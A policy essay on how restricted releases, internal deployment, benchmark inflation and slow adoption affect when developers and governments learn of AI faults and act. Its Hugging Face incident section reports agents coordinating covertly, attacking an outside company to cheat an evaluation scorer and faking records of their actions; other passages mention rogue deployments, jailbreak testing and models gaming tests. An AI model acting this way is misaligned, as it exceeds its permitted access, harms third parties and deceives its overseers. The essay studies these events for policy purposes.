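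By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members. But the partners are vetted defenders scanning their own code, so their results can't show how a criminal, a student or an accountant would use the model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the restriction was short. Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, although it had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

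Because of the classifiers, public use also yields little evidence about the hacking ability that worried Anthropic, so that evidence has to come from testers and vetted users. Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, which should raise r, the chance that someone recognises a failure.

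Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is open only to vetted organisations, although the public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. The public can therefore learn about most of the model's behaviour, but only a few hundred or thousand specialists can learn about the rest.

### Models that only the developer uses

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that companies would first deploy their most advanced systems internally and might never release some of them. The report defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research has a reason not to share it with rivals.

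AI companies have varied in how long they keep new models secret. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. More recently, competition has led companies to release most models fairly soon after testing them, though some of OpenAI's 2026 research models were never meant for release.

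In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare what outsiders learn when a company releases a model publicly and when it uses one internally. A public release generates user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use generates none of these, so outsiders know only what the company discloses. The internal version is also often riskier, because staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it change code or start training runs.

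The developer still sees its own staff's experience, and staff who build AI are probably better than most users at noticing odd behaviour. But they are few, they mostly write code and run experiments, and their employer may lose time or money if they raise an alarm.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used them, for a pilot assessment called the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the assessment found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Participation was voluntary, and the assessment covered one month. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)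 proposes that developers regularly disclose their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, something close to what METR had warned about happened during testing rather than after a public release. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work so that they could cheat.

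The main model involved was one that OpenAI used only internally. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Ordinary use of Sol would probably not have revealed the behaviour, because customers don't run thousands of agents on very hard hacking problems with reduced safeguards. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Because the failure was common in this unusual setting but rare in general use, even a million more customers would have provided little more evidence of it.

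OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some of its training and announced new security measures, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Internal testing can therefore lead a company to change its behaviour before a model reaches any customer.

OpenAI was slow to recognize the warning, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, in a training run. An internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those signs were. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to the cause. OpenAI published its reassuring account of long-running models on 20 July, the day its investigators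 connected its agents to the attack. The account wasn't false, because it concerned a separate, monitored use of a model, but it shows that one team's experience may reveal little about what is happening elsewhere in the company.

The alert came 68 days after the first message, which is nearly the average life of a Mythos version. In the formula's terms, many failures were occurring and r was low.

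The value of r could fall further. METR found that agents had faked the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, though in small and easily spotted tests. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives one investigator's personal view that future agents could cover their tracks better, and that this might be the last clear warning. If she is right, no amount of use would reliably reveal the worst failures, because r would be close to zero for those failures.

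METR's evidence is also incomplete, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly one week of activity, and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. But if OpenAI had not invited METR, outsiders would have had only the company's own account.

### A billion users, and time to adapt

Slow adoption seems less worrying given that more than a billion people already use AI. If each gave it one task a day, and a tenth of those tasks were in a setting where a given failure could occur, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 100 times a day. Even if people reported only one failure in a hundred, developers would hear of one daily. Developers therefore have plenty of experience with the faults of ordinary chatbots, and doubling adoption would add almost nothing. They still have little experience with agents that work unsupervised for days or control important equipment.

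Delay also gives society time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. Adaptation can mean avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage. For example, a company targeted by criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plant misleading documents among its files so that stolen data are worth less.

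Dealing with a risk takes time, because society has to identify it, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. To gain time, they recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually. They also warn that rapid progress could create problems faster than institutions can solve them.

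In their account, information matters as much as time, because people can't prepare for a risk they haven't identified. The three kinds of limited use differ in who gets each. Slow adoption gives society more time and lets it study the model meanwhile. A restricted release gives time to the organisations with access and some information to everyone else. Secret internal use gives the company time but gives others no information.

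Project Glasswing gives an idea of how much time a restricted release provides before similar models become widely available. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models anyone can download trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber ability. Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at about four months. In October, half a year after Mythos Preview, Epoch AI researchers used a downloadable model, GLM 5.3, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

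Defenders used the period of limited access well, but few organisations were included. By June Anthropic had admitted about 200, while estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would need such tools. It also said that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them, so a few more months would have helped these defenders more than adding users.

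### When delay helps and when it hurts

Extending the earlier example lets us compare the two effects. People give a model 100 million tasks a day, a tenth of them in the relevant setting. One relevant task in a million fails, and people report one failure in a hundred. The model then fails ten times a day, and the first report comes after ten days on average. If the developer needs 30 days to make a fix, the fix arrives on day 40, after about 400 failures.

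With a tenth of the use, there is one failure a day. The first report comes after 100 days on average, and the fix comes on day 130, after about 130 failures. Slower adoption prevents two-thirds of the harm but delays the fix by three months.

Which of these is better depends on when a much stronger model arrives with the same fault:

- **After more than 130 days:** the developer learns in time either way, and slow adoption causes fewer failures.
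- **Between 40 and 130 days:** only wide use reveals the fault in time to fix the stronger model.
- **Within 40 days:** neither pace is fast enough, and the developer has to rely on targeted tests and monitoring.

At one new version every 75 days, wide use would have the advantage. This conclusion assumes that each version is much more dangerous than the last, which often isn't true, and that failures are harmful but bearable. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a restricted release with intensive testing is better, even if it teaches less.

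The comparison would favour slow adoption more if benchmarks overstate ability. If real ability doubles half as fast as the scores imply, a step that looks like 75 days of progress takes 150, which is long enough for a fix even with slow adoption. Lessons from one model would also stay relevant for longer. But safety tests are benchmarks too, and they can overstate how well a model behaves. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed what its long-running model did in actual use. If a developer's scores overstate both ability and good behaviour, it has more time than it thinks, but it also has more to learn about how its models behave.

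A different danger of diffusion lag is that adoption may jump before the developer learns of a fault. Suppose adoption in the example stays at a tenth for 75 days and then rises tenfold, as it might if firms started to use up a deployment overhang. By then about 75 failures have occurred, and the chance that nobody has reported one is 0.99^75, or about 47%. In that case, the developer doesn't know about the fault when failures rise from one a day to ten.

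## When to act: policy timing under both explanations

A developer may be able to fix a fault in a month, but a government needs years to hire inspectors, pass a law or retrain displaced workers. It therefore has to start before it knows how serious the problem is. The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness makes it hard to decide what evidence should prompt it to act, because scores may overstate real ability while visible effects lag behind it.

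### Capability triggers and impact triggers

A capability trigger starts a safety measure when tests suggest that an AI system has reached a given level of ability. It fires too early if benchmarks overstate what the system can do. An impact trigger starts a measure when people observe harm or economic change. It fires late if adoption lags, because the system has the ability for some time before anyone sees its effects.

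Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

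In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and stepped up security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was the first model to cross the threshold. Crossing it did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public, but the company did so with stronger protections against harmful hacking and stricter internal isolation, according to its *Safety overview*.

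Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out means accepting some false alarms. Several companies took this approach in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But capability triggers can also prompt action too late. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

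American unemployment insurance has had an impact trigger for decades. The Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of payments in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits meets two conditions. It must average at least 5% over 13 weeks, and that average must be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. This trigger could miss the recent fall in white-collar hiring, because graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim benefits and so don't count towards that share.

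California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has an impact trigger for safety. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law requires only a report at that point, so officials still have to choose a protective measure and put it in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the two kinds of trigger. Its threshold for AI that does AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. This is an effect, but it appears inside the company that built the model, so slow adoption elsewhere can't delay it. The effect is hard to measure, though. METR's autumn estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress would put the company just below the threshold, but that estimate varied widely depending on how the benchmarks were treated.

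Companies can also rewrite their triggers. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and was on version 3.4 five months later. Frequent revision lets a company correct a badly chosen threshold, but it also means outsiders can't rely on the threshold staying the same.

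### A timing example

Suppose an AI system reaches the benchmark score that officials have chosen as a sign of danger. The score overstates the system's ability fourfold, so if time horizons double every four months, AI gains the real ability eight months later. Firms take another 12 months to adopt a system with that ability, and the harm comes from their use of it, so it begins in month 20. The safety measure takes 24 months to prepare.

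If officials start work when they see the score, the measure is ready in month 24, and people are unprotected for four months. If they wait for the harm, it is ready in month 44, and people are unprotected for 24 months.

A cyberattack needs only a few adopters, so the 12-month adoption period gives no protection. The harm can begin in month 8, and even if officials start work when the benchmark score comes out, people are unprotected for 16 months.

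In general, if preparation takes P months, overstatement delays the ability by B months and adoption takes A months, a capability trigger leaves people unprotected for

U = max(0, P − B − A)

with A set to zero for risks that need few adopters. An impact trigger leaves them unprotected for all P months, plus however long it takes someone to recognise the harm.

| What starts the work | Unprotected months, wide adoption needed | Unprotected months, few adopters needed |
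|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 4 | 16 |
| Observed harm | 24 | 24 |
| Benchmark score, with 18 months of preparation already done | 0 | 0 |
| Observed harm, with 18 months of preparation already done | 6 | 6 |

If a measure takes 24 months to put in place, a trigger that fires eight months before the ability exists is still too late. If the score were accurate, the capability trigger would leave a 12-month gap in protection against the first kind of risk and the full 24-month gap against the second.

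Triggering a measure too early is harmful when the measure is quick to impose. A government can restrict a model's release within a month. If it does so when the model reaches a worrying benchmark score, it withholds the model for seven months before the dangerous ability exists, and for 19 months before any harm that depends on wide adoption. Officials could instead prepare as soon as a score looks worrying, or even earlier, and impose restrictions only after a stricter test, such as experts judging the system's work on real tasks.

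### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the newest edition of a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The review doesn't recommend a policy.

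Governments have sometimes acted too early. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. It also argues that heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air from other fuels. In AI, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, its strong reasoning model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

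Acting early on jobs can be costly too. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice about radiologists, hospitals would now be short of them.

Governments can also act too late if forecasts underestimate a technology's growth. The International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for over a decade, repeatedly forecasting that growth would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. An unprepared government may also respond badly once it does act. Lawfare argues that without technical staff and standard ways to evaluate models, American officials surprised by a new ability could be left to choose between cracking down and accepting whatever the model does.

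A rough calculation shows how the two costs compare. Let K be the cost of preparing a measure, h the harm in each unprotected month and q the chance that the harm comes at all. In the example, starting at the score instead of at the harm prevents 20 months of exposure. The price is that officials waste K if the harm never comes. Starting early is worthwhile if

20 · q · h > (1 − q) · K

If preparation costs as much as one month of the harm, a chance of about 5% justifies it, but if it costs as much as 20 months, the chance has to exceed 50%. Hiring a few dozen experts is probably much closer to the first case. A broad ban on new models is closer to the second, because people would also lose everything they would have done with those models. The calculation leaves out irreversible harm, which would favour acting earlier, and bad laws that last for decades, which would favour waiting.

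### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this dilemma in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast of slow effects on jobs but thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people based on anticipated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they want, though they don't rule such interventions out.

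Their main objection is that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would require ever more control. Nuclear non-proliferation worked tolerably well because bombs need enriched uranium, but it still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck. The techniques are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later withdrew most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

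They would instead invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. In cybersecurity, this means using AI to look for flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report them. In biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They note that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that free access to these tools mostly helped defenders.

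That comparison has weakened since May, because GPT-6 Astra can take over a whole undefended network, while the older tools only found flaws. Resilience measures might still work against such a model, but defenders have to install them first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Defenders do have to wait, so resilience spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic benefits to spread. Measures spread over thousands of hospitals and town councils have an especially long P, which is a strong reason to start them before any trigger fires.

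The two recognise that resilience is politically difficult because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and American government is bad at all of these. The president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies, and such an order has the moral appeal of burdening the firms that create the risk.

### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project proposes far more control. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without action, but the United States and China make a deal that delays it to 2040.

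Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, explains how this would work. Because neither country trusts the other, both would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The group behind Plan A estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability in steps, pausing in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts. Those systems would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, while guards and other AIs watch them.

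Kokotajlo gave his reasons in an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on finding each fault and fixing it. They might also have to stop and retrain their systems several times on the way to superintelligence. He thinks the few months a company might spare in a race wouldn't be enough.

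One of the plan's principles deals with the gap between ability and use. Kokotajlo thinks it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs before their own, but they are now doing the reverse. If the public had access to nearly the best systems, and companies published their research methods, less unused capability would build up among a few people.

The plan's own supporters put the probability of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

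A deal that collapses could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the deal, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040, while research on better software stood still. If the deal then collapsed, companies could race ahead with vastly more chips than before. To address this, Plan A would put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each side would destroy its own machines rather than let its rival seize them. But it is hard to count on a government destroying some of its most valuable property during a crisis.

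A slowdown is especially hard to time when benchmarks overstate real-world usefulness. The same co-author argues that a slowdown that begins too early or is badly run can do more harm than good. It can use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals, and researchers may spend the time studying systems unlike the ones that turn out to be dangerous. If the 50% chance of breakdown were spread evenly over the decade, a deal that began eight months too soon would have about a 4.5% chance of collapsing before the dangerous ability existed.

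The co-author guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% with none. These are the estimates of one person, who helped design the plan. But if they are roughly right, how well governments run a slowdown matters more than whether it lasts five years or ten.

Plan A also depends on fast progress. Alexander writes that if AI will only produce some impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan doesn't matter much. An unofficial guide, *A short summary of AI 2040*, expresses regret that the scenario includes little about what to do if AI improves more slowly than expected.

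Alexander says the equipment for checking data centres would take one to two years to develop, so work that began now would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. The AI Futures Project forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. If progress is that fast, a government that waited for a crisis would have no equipment ready to verify a deal.

### Building capacity before deciding

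Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy called "radical optionality" that commits governments to much less. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock argue that AI might transform the economy within ten years, that nobody knows what AI that powerful will do, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. A government that starts only once the danger is obvious will therefore probably be too late.

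Winter and Bullock recommend requiring AI companies to publish safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to government, followed by outside audits. They would also protect employees who report dangers, improve security at AI companies and pay enough to attract technical experts. One American proposal under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

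For stricter rules, they suggest "if-then" commitments, which take effect only when a specified condition is met, and definitions that a regulator can update without a new law. Such definitions would have solved the problem with SB 1047's cost threshold. They acknowledge the drawback that this gives regulators more power with less direct democratic control.

Critics could say that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock partly accept this and deliberately leave emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Reporting rules and higher pay for experts are much harder to abuse in this way.

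Their argument on spending is less convincing. They say that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. That reasoning would justify nearly any project, including rival ones, so it doesn't help rank them. Expertise is also scarcer than money. Few people can evaluate advanced AI, and an expert who is writing reporting rules isn't helping a hospital secure its network.

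### What works under either explanation

All three proposals share some first steps, even though their proponents disagree by decades about when AI will transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor note that both camps favour transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and they had found similar common ground in their joint essay with the AI 2027 team. Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures includes whistleblower protection and technical capacity in government.

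| Measure | If benchmarks overstate ability | If adoption lags |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Outsiders learn where systems fall short of their scores | Outsiders learn of harm among early users before most firms adopt |
| Technical experts in government | They can recognise an inflated score | They can act before effects reach the statistics |
| Measuring real use | Provides a check on the scores | Shows how much unused ability has built up |
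| Pause in development | Begins too soon and may collapse before it is needed | Begins on time |
| Release limits | Withhold a useful tool that is less dangerous than it looks | Give defenders some months, but add to unused ability |
| Labour-market programmes | Prepare workers for changes that may be years away | Needed, perhaps at short notice |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises where AI researchers from around the world agree, adds a reason for the first row. Better reporting from developers would give safety researchers evidence they can't now collect. The document also describes safety and risk as a leading obstacle to AI adoption. If so, convincing evidence of safety might speed up adoption, and a government that makes AI safer should expect AI's economic effects sooner.

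Release limits are already in use. In mid-2026 the American government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, according to the commentary *It is not normal*. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, on condition that Anthropic look for security risks and report malicious activity. The government also asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

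A short delay of this kind can give defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that and regard testing before release as one of the milder interventions. But Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and can draw money away from fixing the weak systems that attackers exploit. Whether a limit is worth these drawbacks depends on how dangerous the model is, and judging that requires the experts in the table's second row.

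To prepare for AI's effects on jobs, governments could write the rules for income support or retraining now and tie payments to a measure that would detect a fall in hiring, such as the employment rate of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. If benchmarks overstate ability, payments would not start and the programme would cost little. If there is a deployment overhang and firms suddenly start to use it, payments would start without a new law. It is hard to choose a measure that responds to AI but not to every recession.

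Some organisations already plan this way. In July, the Partnership on AI brought together 46 people from AI companies, unions and other groups to work through two very different futures and look for steps worth taking in 2026 in either one (*Planning for More Than One Future*, 2026). The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British policymakers a similar exercise. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, which suggests how long even the planning can take.

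### Near and distant deadlines for safety researchers

Safety researchers face a similar choice. They can do quick work on today's systems, such as better monitoring of agents, or slower work that pays off only if there is time to finish it. Let q be the chance that the deadline is near, meaning that dangerous AI arrives before the slow project is done. The quick project is worth 1 if the deadline is near and keeps a share t of that value if the deadline is distant. The slow one is worth nothing if the deadline is near and v if it is distant. The slow project is the better choice if

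v − t > q/(1 − q)

Suppose v is 2. If quick work loses most of its value as AI changes, so that t is 0.2, the slow project is the better choice as long as the chance of a near deadline is below 64%. If t is 0.8, the limit falls to 55%. The *Five counterintuitive insights* essay gives a reason to expect a low t, since much safety research from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have been useless for the models that followed. Slow projects that assume today's designs face the same risk, so the best slow work would stay useful after such a change. Examples are hardware for checking data centres, testing methods and training for government experts.

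If benchmarks overstate what AI can do, a near deadline is less likely for every risk, whereas slow adoption makes it less likely only for harms that need wide adoption. Slow adoption can therefore be a reason to choose longer projects for a researcher who studies hospitals' over-reliance on AI, but not for one who studies automated AI research or cyberattacks.

If a near deadline means AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, someone who trusts Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts equally would put q at 35% or a little more, which is low enough to favour slow work under either value of t. But the numbers for v and t are invented, and a researcher with a rare skill in monitoring agents should probably use it now, whatever the formula gives. Colleagues' choices also matter, because the tenth team on one problem usually adds less than the first team on another.

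If benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness, that also affects how much help safety researchers can expect from AI. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that huge numbers of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years. If AI's research judgment lags its scores, people have more time before the deadline but must do more of the work themselves. That strengthens the case for training new safety researchers now, since a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031.
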